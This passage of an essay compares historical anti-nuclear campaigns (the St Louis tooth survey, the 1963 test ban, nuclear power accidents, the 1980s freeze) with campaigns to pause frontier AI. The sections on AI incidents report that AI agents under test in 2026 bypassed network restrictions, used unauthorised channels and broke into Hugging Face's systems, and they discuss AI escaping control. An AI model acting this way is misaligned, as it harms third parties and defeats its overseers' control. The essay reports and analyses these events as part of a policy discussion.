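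About 32 per cent of a front tooth's crown forms before birth and the other 68 per cent after it. The mother's diet contained about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk did, but strontium reached the fetus 18 per cent as readily as calcium. A bottle-fed baby lived on milk and took up strontium about 80 per cent as readily as calcium. K, the ratio of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in the tooth to that in milk, is therefore 0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.64. Rosenthal reports 0.63. The strontium-90 in teeth thus rose in proportion to the strontium-90 in milk.

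In St Louis, the front teeth of children born between 1952 and 1954 contained about 0.45 picocuries (trillionths of a curie, a unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium. The figure was 3.46 for children born in 1958 and 10.6 for those born in late 1963 and early 1964. Popular accounts put the total rise at thirty-fold, fifty-fold or a hundred-fold. They differ partly because they start from different years, when the level was close to zero. The highest readings came too late to influence the 1963 treaty, because children born that year did not lose their front teeth until about 1970.

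None of this showed that fallout had made any child ill. The survey did not follow the children's health, and no one could match a reading from a batch of crushed teeth to one child's medical history. Rosenthal wrote in the early 1970s that the effects of such levels were unknown, but he thought they might include a rise in genetic mutations that would take three or four generations to appear.

About 100,000 unused teeth survived in storage, and researchers at Harvard are now tracing the donors. For the project's first large cancer study, *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, Leung, Tang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,209 donors about cancer and compared their answers with where they had lived as children. Waste from wartime uranium processing had contaminated the creek. The odds of radiation-sensitive cancers were 1.85 times as high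 for donors who had lived within a kilometre of it as for those who had lived more than 20 kilometres away. The team used distance from the creek because it did not yet have radioactivity readings from the donors' teeth, so the result doesn't measure the effect of fallout from bomb tests. Wittner, in *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing*, expects the Harvard project to settle the question of fallout. That seems optimistic, because it will be hard to separate the effect of a small dose from the effects of everything else that has happened to the donors in 60 years.

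### Why a tooth was persuasive

Parents could be reassured by the milk figures only if they trusted the government's choice of a safe limit. The tooth results were disturbing whatever the limit was, because they showed that material from bombs was inside children's bodies and that later-born children had more of it. Families who sent in teeth had helped produce the evidence, so they had a reason to want the results. One parent asked for any results on strontium-90 in "our children and what it is doing". The committee's neutrality also made the results harder to dismiss as propaganda.

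The Appendix adds that the survey changed the usual picture of nuclear danger. In 1961 magazines and television were full of depictions of Soviet attacks and families in shelters. The teeth showed a danger that came from American as well as Soviet tests and was present in everyday life.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly letters from people who had already chosen to take part. The dates also limit what the survey can have achieved. Boyer reports that by late 1959, two years before Reiss published anything, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the halt in testing then in force. That halt began in October 1958 and the survey in December, so the survey could not have helped to bring it about, although the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that it did. The survey gave an existing campaign better evidence and a great deal of publicity.

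### From moratorium to treaty

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his administration had no plans for nuclear arms control. By September 1956 he had ordered a study of a test ban, citing public concern about radiation. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own in March 1958, which put him in a difficult position. He complained that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a voluntary moratorium that October while they negotiated a treaty.

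The moratorium lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union broke it at the end of August 1961, and the United States soon resumed testing underground. President John F. Kennedy waited about eight months before he allowed American tests in the atmosphere again. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* attributes the delay to renewed protest.

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both leaders keener on an agreement. Cousins was about to visit the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on behalf of the Pope. Kennedy asked him to tell Khrushchev that the US government wanted peaceful relations and a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours in December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter of proposals.

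The talks then stalled over how many inspections each side could make on the other's territory to check for secret tests. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three a year because he thought the Americans would settle for that. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. Cousins went back in April 1963 and, after six hours, got Khrushchev to accept that the dispute had been an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech offering the Soviet people a new relationship, and wrote a draft that the president's speechwriter used. Kennedy gave the speech on 10 June and announced a halt to American tests in the atmosphere.

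On 25 July the negotiators in Moscow agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It left underground tests legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy set up a citizens' committee to win public support for the treaty, and Cousins directed much of the work. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

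### How much the campaign caused

Wittner argued in a talk that public pressure led directly to both the moratorium and the treaty, according to a Wilson Center summary. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, likewise attributed the treaty to "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling the main credit for pushing Kennedy towards it.

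Boyer has no doubt that the campaign increased opposition to testing, but he observes that opposition fell when relations with the Soviet Union were tense and rose when they improved. Some of the public pressure that seemed to push governments towards an agreement therefore resulted from what the governments were already doing.

The evidence is strongest for the moratorium, because Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about public opinion while they were making the decision. Those complaints are better evidence than officials' later tributes. But both men were also responding to allied governments and to the Soviet halt to testing.

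The missile crisis is a strong rival to the campaign as an explanation for the treaty. The campaigners wanted an end to all tests, but the governments banned only those that spread fallout. These were also the easiest to detect from abroad, so the governments avoided the dispute over inspections. The campaign probably did much to keep a test ban on the agenda until the crisis made a deal possible, but it could not make the governments accept a full ban.

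Cousins is hard to fit into either account. He was a private citizen who led a protest group, but also an editor whom both the Pope and the president trusted. Wittner thinks leading a movement made him more influential than he would have been as an editor alone. AI campaigners who want to copy him would need both a movement and access to leaders.

### Testing goes underground

The treaty reduced the strontium-90 in milk, as many parents had wanted. In St Louis it fell from about 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 by 1967. It then levelled off, and Rosenthal concluded that new fallout was still arriving. France and China, which had not signed the treaty, were still testing in the atmosphere.

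For those who wanted disarmament, the treaty was a much smaller success. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept developing weapons, and the United States did not stop testing until 1992. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* explains that public pressure for a full ban weakened once fallout was no longer a major worry. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent by 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

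SANE had hoped that people who joined over contaminated milk would stay to oppose the weapons. Most did not, but its leaders were not clearly wrong to campaign on fallout. A campaign against the arms race alone might never have attracted those people, and fallout from the tests would have continued to contaminate milk with strontium.

### What could play the tooth's part for AI

People who warn about frontier AI also need to make an unfamiliar danger visible, and one way is to show legislators what a system can do. A politician who watches an AI break into a computer or imitate a colleague's voice may learn more than from a table of test scores. But the demonstrator has chosen the example, and it shows what the system could do rather than any harm it has done. A fictional film such as *Slaughterbots*, about killer drones, can frighten people without showing that any real system could do what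 it depicts.

Incident databases collect reports of real harms and near misses involving AI. They are useful for showing how many different things can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to whether the danger is growing, because the number of entries also depends on how many people use AI and how closely journalists are watching. The St Louis survey, by contrast, could use the same method to compare children born in different years.

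Independent investigations are probably the closest match to the St Louis committee's work. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published one into how OpenAI's AI agents had behaved when they broke into another company, Hugging Face. Like the committee, METR was an outsider examining something that had actually happened. But such an investigation needs records that the AI company holds, whereas the committee got its evidence by post from thousands of families. The public has no obvious way to help collect evidence about what happens inside an AI laboratory.

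The larger difference is that strontium-90 was already in children's bones. The illness it might cause was uncertain and years away, but Rosenthal could calculate the exposure from a given level in milk. There is no comparable exposure to superintelligence. An agent that breaks into a company shows how today's systems behave, but nobody can calculate from such incidents the probability that a future system will escape human control, so people who agree on every detail of an incident can still disagree about that probability.

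Campaigners who rely on incidents also risk a compromise like the one in 1963. Companies might contain their systems well enough to make break-ins rare while they keep training more powerful systems. Better containment would be a real improvement, as cleaner milk was, but it would remove the evidence most likely to persuade the public without giving PauseAI the pause it wants.

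## Nuclear power and the accidents that changed opinion

The campaign against weapons tests lost much of its support once parents stopped worrying about fallout in milk. By contrast, accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 brought opponents of nuclear power a far larger audience than they had won by argument. Harrison lists Fukushima among the "warning shots" that he thinks helped protests to succeed. If he is right, campaigners against frontier AI may achieve little until something goes badly wrong. The history of nuclear power supports this only in part, because the movement won some clear victories before any of these accidents.

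### Opposition before the accidents

In February 1975 winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in south-west Germany. Many locals worried less about radiation than about steam from the cooling towers, which they thought would bring fog to their vineyards. Police cleared the site, a much larger crowd took it back, and the utility never built the reactor. Two years later police arrested about 1,400 people who had occupied the construction site at Seabrook in New Hampshire. That protest inspired others, but one of the plant's two planned reactors still opened in 1990.

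Austrian opponents of nuclear power won a national referendum in November 1978, almost five months before the accident at Three Mile Island. Voters rejected the opening of a finished plant at Zwentendorf by about 50.5 per cent to 49.5, and parliament then banned nuclear power. Some conservatives voted no to embarrass the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had staked his authority on the plant, and the margin was so small that they may have decided the result. But there would probably have been no vote without an organised opposition.

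### What the accidents changed

At Three Mile Island part of a reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped and investigators attributed no deaths to the accident. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* says that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown that had opened days earlier, contributed to the public reaction. The United States did not commit to a new reactor for nearly three decades. In 1980 Swedes voted to phase out nuclear power, though Sweden later abandoned its deadline for doing so and still runs reactors.

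Chernobyl was far worse, and its fallout reached much of Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and their government closed the country's plants, but France kept opening reactors into the 1990s. After Fukushima, Germany and Switzerland decided to give up nuclear power, and Japan shut all its reactors for a time. China suspended new approvals but soon resumed building, and Britain still planned to build new plants.

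The French saw the same news as the Germans, so the accidents alone cannot explain why the two countries chose differently. French governments of both left and right had backed nuclear power, and the state controlled the company that ran the reactors. Germans worried by an accident could vote for the Green party, which was founded partly on opposition to nuclear power, as Deschenes (2022) notes in *Out of phase*.

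Governments can also turn back toward nuclear power. By 2022, South Korea had put its own phase-out on hold because of concerns about energy security, and the United States was offering money to keep struggling plants open.

### Costs and demand

The American nuclear boom had ended before the accident at Three Mile Island. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but it grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities found they had ordered more plants than they needed. Building costs and interest rates were also rising. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974, so the accident can at most have helped to prolong the gap in construction by preventing a recovery.

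Costs rose in other countries too. *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) criticises a more optimistic survey for omitting West Germany, Canada and India, where costs had increased, from its comparison with renewable energy. It also argues that France's reactors cost €106 billion to build, including interest, rather than the survey's €73 billion. France built them anyway, which suggests that high costs deter construction most where private companies have to raise the money.

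Accidents and protest can themselves raise costs, so the causes cannot be completely separated. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each plant. Seabrook's first reactor was ready in 1986, but after Chernobyl the governor of neighbouring Massachusetts refused to join the planning. The reactor did not receive its full licence for more than three years. During that time it earned nothing while interest on its debts mounted, and its main owner went bankrupt.

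### Germany's exit

Germany is the best case for studying the effect of an accident, because economic conditions did not force its reactors to close. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) attributes the closures to long-running campaigns and a sudden rise in perceived risk after Fukushima. Nuclear plants had been producing about a quarter of the country's electricity.

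Germany's plan to close its nuclear reactors predated the Fukushima accident. The Social Democrats and Greens, who formed a government in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition then extended the life of the newest reactors into the 2030s. After the accident on 11 March 2011, about 250,000 people protested across Germany. Merkel's government almost immediately suspended the extensions and took eight older reactors offline. That month the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl. By May the federal government had returned to a version of the old plan. The eight reactors never reopened, and Germany's last three closed in 2023.

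Fukushima therefore brought the exit forward by a decade or more, but the movement had already put it on the agenda. Harrison's figure of 10 to 30 percentage points for the influence of protest seems reasonable for the marches of 2011. It seems too low if it is meant to include the campaigning since Wyhl, because without that campaigning Merkel would have had no earlier plan to return to.

Harrison also concludes that activists can overwhelm corporate interests. The four companies that owned Germany's reactors opposed the closures, but they had less to lose than it seemed. A tax on nuclear fuel would have taken much of the profit from running the reactors longer, and the companies also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors had closed. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that annual operating profits fell by $1.6 billion at nuclear plants and rose by about $0.7 billion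 at coal plants. Germany could also draw on its neighbours for electricity, which *Green governments* (2020) says made the quick closures possible.

### The price of closing the reactors

To estimate what Germany's exit cost, Jarvis and colleagues predicted how much each power plant would generate in a given hour with the reactors closed and with them running, and attributed the difference to the phase-out. They made these predictions with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They trained it on hourly data on electricity demand, wind and solar output, prices and weather from 2010 to 2017, and on the output of individual plants from 2015 onward.

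The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Using each plant's emission rates and earlier estimates of the harm from air pollution, the team calculated that the closures caused more than 1,100 extra deaths a year. At $7.9 million per life, a standard type of figure in such studies, those deaths cost $8.7 billion a year. The closures also added 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which cost $1.8 billion at $50 a tonne. Together with the higher cost of producing and importing electricity, the total was about $12 billion a year.

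Environmental groups reply that renewable energy replaced the reactors. Renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and coal plants generated about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010. But if the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead. Germany could therefore have avoided the 1,100 deaths, but they do not mean that its air got worse.

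Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) acknowledges that its estimate depends on rough assumptions and counts only deaths in Germany, although pollution crosses borders. It values the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste at about $3 per megawatt-hour, or less than $200 million a year. Even large errors would not close the gap between that benefit and the estimated costs.

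The journal version, Jarvis (2022), *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by the same three economists, lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. By a rough calculation, if a disaster cost €500 billion, the phase-out would break even only if the closed reactors would otherwise have caused one every 60 to 170 years. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only two accidents of their scale in roughly 20,000 combined years of reactor operation, a rate that implies one about every thousand years for ten reactors.

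*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates 5,800 deaths in total. That is fewer than 500 a year over the 12 years to 2023, less than half the 2020 figure. Estimates depend on what each team assumes would have happened without the phase-out. WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, assumes that every reactor would have stayed open until March 2026, though ageing plants would have needed new investment and political support to keep running.

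In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the exit from nuclear power. Deschenes suggests that people may not have known the costs, and that an accident is easy to picture, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. The Toulouse comment makes a similar point. According to it, better figures would probably not have changed the government's decision, given the television pictures from Japan.

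### Andrew Ng's warning

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2026) uses nuclear power as a warning against AI campaigners. He writes that oil companies spent years spreading fear of nuclear power, and that the resulting lack of reactors led to "millions of premature deaths" from air pollution. He fears that exaggerated worries about AI will deprive people of its benefits in the same way.

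Ng gives no source for the claim of millions of deaths. The German estimates range from hundreds to about a thousand deaths a year. Reaching millions requires assuming that, without public fear, reactors would have spread across the world for decades and replaced coal, despite the costs that had already ended the American boom. The oil industry's role also cannot explain the opposition at Wyhl, where local farmers had their own reasons to object.

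He is right that a movement can do harm by stopping something useful, and that the harm may be hard to see. The analogy is weaker on what replaces the technology. Germans still needed electricity when the reactors closed, and some of it came from coal, which was already known to kill people. A pause would leave existing AI in use, so the harm would come from delaying benefits such as new medicines. That harm could be large, but nobody can calculate it the way they can estimate coal deaths from a power plant's emissions.

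The comparison also assumes that the fears are exaggerated, which is what Ng and the campaigners disagree about. The operating record of reactors helps settle that question for nuclear power, but superintelligence has no record. Germany's experience better supports PauseAI's insistence on an international pause. Germany replaced part of its lost nuclear power with imports, and a country that paused AI alone could similarly end up importing more advanced AI from its rivals.

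### The AI incidents of 2026

Harrison wrote in 2023 that AI had not yet had a warning shot comparable to Hiroshima. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI later described the incident as a warning.

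Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, but that does not rule it out as a trigger event, since investigators attributed no deaths to Three Mile Island either. People near the Pennsylvania plant, however, could tell how close they lived and had reason to think they might be victims. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people fled. Hugging Face, the direct victim of the break-in, was a company that most people had no dealings with, and the public heard about the break-in only after it was over.

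The incident did increase volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, which doubled to about 100 a week. They then reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Formosa Deportiva reports both figures, and srednja.hr's Croatian article *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits the 681 to the Guardian. The figures probably come from PauseAI itself, and they count people who offered to help, whether or not they went on to do so.

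Coxon's warning may not be the only reason that nearly seven times as many people volunteered after it as after the break-in. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, and the events of July may have made his warning more believable. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull the Plug, was alarmed first by the Hugging Face attack and then by Coxon. Ng, citing a British study of arguments against AI, says that warnings of extinction like Coxon's have largely failed with the public. But such a warning may leave most people unmoved and still persuade several hundred to volunteer.

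Coxon warned people that they could be among the victims, which had not been apparent from the Hugging Face incident. Coxon also blamed the race between companies, which is harder to explain away than a security failure at one company. After Chernobyl, Western governments could blame Soviet design and management, but that excuse was much less convincing after Fukushima, because Japan was a rich democracy known for its engineering. If similar break-ins involve several leading AI companies, it will be harder to treat them as one company's carelessness.

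Even when it is clear who or what is to blame for an accident, people still need an explanation of why it calls for a particular policy. Chris, a marcher in London, told a reporter that cyber security was important but separate from the greater danger he saw in more powerful systems. Campaigners have to connect the two for people who would otherwise be satisfied with better security.

Nuclear campaigners had years to make their case before the accidents, and they often started from local complaints. Data centres may give AI campaigners a similar start. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity better known for defending green belt land, says its supporter list has grown from 400 to 4,000 amid plans for at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, calls data centres a "very physical, concrete object of protest". Their neighbours may have no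 interest in superintelligence, just as many people at Wyhl were worried about their grapes. Blocking a data centre may only move it elsewhere, but the people who organised against it would already know one another if a serious AI accident happened.

AI campaigners would also need something specific to ask for. Merkel could act within weeks of Fukushima because an earlier German government had already negotiated a timetable for ending nuclear power. PauseAI has proposed a treaty, but no government has negotiated terms for a pause that it could adopt while an accident was still in the news.

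## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze started with a specific demand that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. The demand first appeared in a four-page paper. Within three years, about a third of American voters had been able to vote on it in state ballots, and the House of Representatives had passed a version of it. Neither government adopted the freeze, but by the end of the decade both were dismantling missiles.

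Some AI campaigners now treat the freeze as their model. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues for this in *Freeze AI!*, a piece in The Nation adapted from his 2026 book *Obsolete*. Whether the freeze is a good model depends largely on whether the campaign contributed to the dismantling.

### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg entered arms control as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. According to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a chapter on the campaign, she learned there that the Americans had insisted on seven inspections a year in the 1963 test-ban talks while the Soviets would accept only three, and she wondered why nobody had settled on five. She went on to a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded a small research institute nearby. In April 1980 she published "A Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race".

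Others had proposed a freeze before Forsberg. President Lyndon Johnson suggested one in the 1960s, and in 1979 Senator Mark Hatfield proposed freezing the deployment of strategic weapons. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* notes that peace groups also had their own versions. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body, wanted a unilateral American freeze, and Mobilization for Survival wanted a three-year moratorium that included nuclear power. Forsberg's proposal left out nuclear power and called for a mutual halt.

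Randall Forsberg had thought about what ordinary people would support. She wrote that most of them avoided campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked one side to give something up. Opponents of a particular missile had to argue about its accuracy and purpose, while supporters of a freeze only had to believe that the United States and the Soviet Union both had enough weapons. The Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race said the two countries had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build 20,000 more.

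The proposed freeze was mutual, which addressed the concern that the Soviets would keep building weapons while the United States stopped. In a New York Times/CBS poll, 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, but about as many opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Forsberg therefore stressed that a freeze would preserve the existing balance between the two countries. Her opponents spent much of the next four years arguing that no such balance existed.

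George Kennan, who had shaped American policy early in the Cold War, and William Colby, a former director of the CIA, endorsed the Call. Their support fits Meyer's argument in *How to Save the World* that movements against nuclear weapons grow when experts who are losing the debate inside government turn to the public for help.

Activists held a conference in Washington in March 1981 to plan the campaign, but they disagreed about its purpose. Some considered the freeze worth winning for its own sake. Others, including Forsberg, saw it as a first step towards challenging militarism more broadly, and a few wanted to oppose American interventions in poor countries straight away. The activists decided to campaign on the freeze alone. As Forsberg wanted, the movement became "very middle class".

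### From town meetings to Central Park

Randall Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, was already testing the idea in western Massachusetts. He and other activists collected 12,000 signatures to put a mutual freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts. In November 1980, 59 per cent of voters there approved it. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned for more weapons, won the presidency on the same day. Of the 33 communities in those districts that voted for Reagan, 30 also voted for the freeze.

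The campaign next went to New England's town meetings, where residents vote directly on local business. Sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze resolutions in March 1981. A year later 159 of Vermont's 180 towns did so. In Cornwall the resolution came up between items on a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a car park. Opponents complained that a town had no business advising the president on foreign policy, and in Northfield the resolution lost by one vote. The votes were not binding, but they were easy to organise and gave people who would never have attended a peace rally a reason to discuss the arms race.

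Reagan's administration helped the campaign grow. It ordered new missiles and bombers, and some of its officials talked about nuclear war as something the country could fight and survive. One defence official said everybody would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around" and the United States could recover in two to four years.

On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, freeze supporters marched to New York's Central Park. Macmillan puts the crowd at about 750,000 and Maar at nearly a million. By either count, it was the largest protest in US history up to then.

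That November, nine states voted on a freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. About 18 million people voted on the question nationwide, and 60 per cent said yes. The closest win was in California. State law there did not allow a ballot measure on national policy, so Nick and Jo Seidita, the couple who started the California campaign, worded Proposition 12 as an instruction to the governor to write to the president.

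Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman, paid for much of the California campaign and changed its message. He added a promise that the United States would verify Soviet compliance, and removed a call to spend the savings on social needs because polls suggested it might lose the campaign nearly 10 per cent of voters. The ballot measure passed by 52 per cent to 48, so his changes may have saved it. But the campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and one activist complained that it had failed to build local networks that could produce 100 letters to a politician at short notice.

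### The churches

According to The Nation, Maar concludes in a later book on the freeze that religious groups were the most important supporters of disarmament. The Catholic bishops mattered most. In November 1982, 276 of them met in Washington to debate a letter to American Catholics that condemned the arms race and rejected talk of "winnable" nuclear wars. The letter accepted nuclear deterrence only as a step towards disarmament. The bishops also endorsed a freeze.

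They could reach millions of parishioners through their churches, and their opposition to abortion made it hard to dismiss them as part of the left. They also worried the White House for electoral reasons. Reagan had won Catholic voters by only 47 per cent to 46 in 1980, and his party lost ground with them in the 1982 midterm elections. An anonymous memo that circulated in the administration that December proposed talking more about abortion to draw Catholics' attention away from the freeze.

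Evangelical leaders were split over the freeze. Billy Graham, the best-known preacher in the country, spoke in favour of it. Jerry Falwell, who led the conservative Moral Majority, bought full-page newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks". A Gallup poll found that evangelicals favoured a freeze by more than three to one. In a speech in Florida in March 1983, Reagan asked the National Association of Evangelicals to oppose the freeze. The speech is now famous for his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire".

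### Reagan's response and the House vote

In a radio address in April 1982, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." White House memos from that spring, which Maar found in Reagan's presidential library, show aides working out how to weaken the campaign. One aide, Red Cavaney, advised against mocking its supporters, because many of them held their views on moral grounds. Another, James Cicconi, argued that the administration could not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the word "freeze".

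Later in the year, Reagan became less friendly to the campaign. He said that foreign agents who wanted to weaken America were manipulating sincere people. According to The Nation, the FBI and the CIA found no evidence for this, and the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but failed. The charge was also odd because the campaign wanted the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons too.

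Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a freeze resolution in February 1982. The House narrowly rejected one version that August, but supporters gained 26 seats in the midterm elections, and in May 1983 the House passed another by 278 votes to 149. By then its sponsors had accepted so many amendments that it required very little. It was not binding, covered only weapons for which both countries could agree on verification, and allowed the United States to abandon the freeze if negotiated reductions did not follow within a set time. Within weeks both houses of Congress voted to fund the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution that autumn.

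In March 1983, while the House was still debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a shield that would destroy incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him in July 1982, partly as a "uniquely effective reply" to the freeze. Critics doubted that SDI could work and called it "Star Wars". But like the freeze campaign, it appealed to Americans' fear of nuclear war, and it didn't require them to trust the Soviet Union. Their trust fell further in September, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course.

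### *The Day After* and the 1984 election

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas. The film-makers meant it to be apolitical, and ABC cut a scene in which an American missile bound for Europe sets off the war. But a freeze activist led the publicity without the network's knowledge or consent, and local groups arranged screenings, so the campaign was able to use a $7 million film without having to make one.

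The administration's staff had drawn up a list of 26 possible responses to the broadcast, none of which disputed the horror it showed. Officials instead argued that people should support Reagan's policies to prevent such a war. Secretary of State George Shultz made this argument in an interview straight after the film, and an allied group arranged 110 press conferences for the next morning. The film left viewers frightened of nuclear war but gave them no reason to prefer either a freeze or a missile shield. It also aired too late to help the freeze resolution in either house of Congress.

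Every major Democratic candidate for president in 1984 endorsed a freeze. Walter Mondale won the nomination but lost 49 states to Reagan. The election was a poorer test of the campaign than it seemed, because polls still showed at least 70 per cent support for a mutual freeze and Mondale had not made arms control a central issue. Reagan had also begun to sound like a candidate for peace. In one speech that year he imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple sheltering in the same room and talking about their children. Kehler later regretted tying the campaign to politicians who had joined it only because they disliked Reagan. The movement shrank after the election and eventually merged with SANE, the group that had campaigned against nuclear tests in the 1950s.

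### What the freeze achieved

In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated their medium-range missiles. Further agreements followed, and the two countries' arsenals eventually shrank by more than 80 per cent, far more than a freeze would have achieved.

Maar and Wittner give the campaign much of the credit. The best evidence for their view is the White House memos, which show officials treating the freeze as a serious threat and changing what the president said to meet it. The dates also support their view, because Reagan had softened his language by 1984, before Gorbachev took power in 1985. But most of the memos are about public relations. Cavaney wanted to "counter the public momentum", which doesn't show that he wanted a treaty.

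Other historians think Reagan needed no pressure. Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, argue that he had always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. His private behaviour supports them. After an early viewing of *The Day After*, he wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", and within days he was talking to Shultz about proposing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. He and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to do so at a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, when the campaign was no longer strong enough to force him. Maar replies that Reagan left nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control, and that public pressure made the administration reconsider. Both could be true if Reagan already wanted abolition and the campaign made it politically useful to pursue.

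Those who credit the American build-up can point to the missiles in Europe. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s, which were aimed at Western Europe. The Soviets refused, the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, and the 1987 treaty eliminated both kinds. A freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place and given the United States no new missiles to trade for them. This sequence of events is also the best support for the columnist Charles Krauthammer's view that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Forsberg's supporters could answer that the freeze was only meant as a first step toward reductions, and that one more type of missile hardly mattered to countries with 50,000 weapons between them.

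However, the build-up does not explain why the Soviet government agreed when it did. It walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived, and accepted their elimination only under Gorbachev, who had stopped nuclear tests unilaterally and wanted to reform his country. Meyer argues that the freeze campaign pushed Reagan back towards arms control, which gave Gorbachev the leverage to continue his reforms. That is plausible, but confirming it would take evidence of how Gorbachev and his colleagues made their decisions, not just White House memos.

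Meyer also warns against relying on politicians' memoirs, because leaders seldom admit that protesters influenced them. He suggests looking instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without a movement. Reagan's change of tone fits that description fairly well, but the treaties don't, because Gorbachev's arrival could also explain them. Harrison likewise guesses that protest had more influence on Reagan's shift than on the treaties.

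The campaign may even have helped prevent a larger agreement. The Reykjavik summit failed because Reagan would not give up SDI, and Teller's letter suggests that fear of the freeze might have made SDI more attractive to him.

Critics on the left think the campaign was too polite to achieve much. Howard Lisnoff, who went door to door for it in Rhode Island, wrote in CounterPunch that it "made no demands on power". He remembered a man who worked at a nuclear submarine yard and signed the petition happily, because signing it meant nothing. The MX vote supports Lisnoff, since politicians who had backed the freeze could fund a new missile the same month. Macmillan agrees that the lack of a militant wing made the movement easier to co-opt. But the memos contradict Lisnoff's claim that Reagan completely ignored the freeze.

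Protest in Britain was militant, unlike the American campaign. Women camped outside the air base at Greenham Common from 1981 and blockaded it, and in December 1982 about 30,000 women linked arms around its nine-mile fence. The American cruise missiles they opposed still arrived on schedule in 1983.

### The campaign to freeze AI

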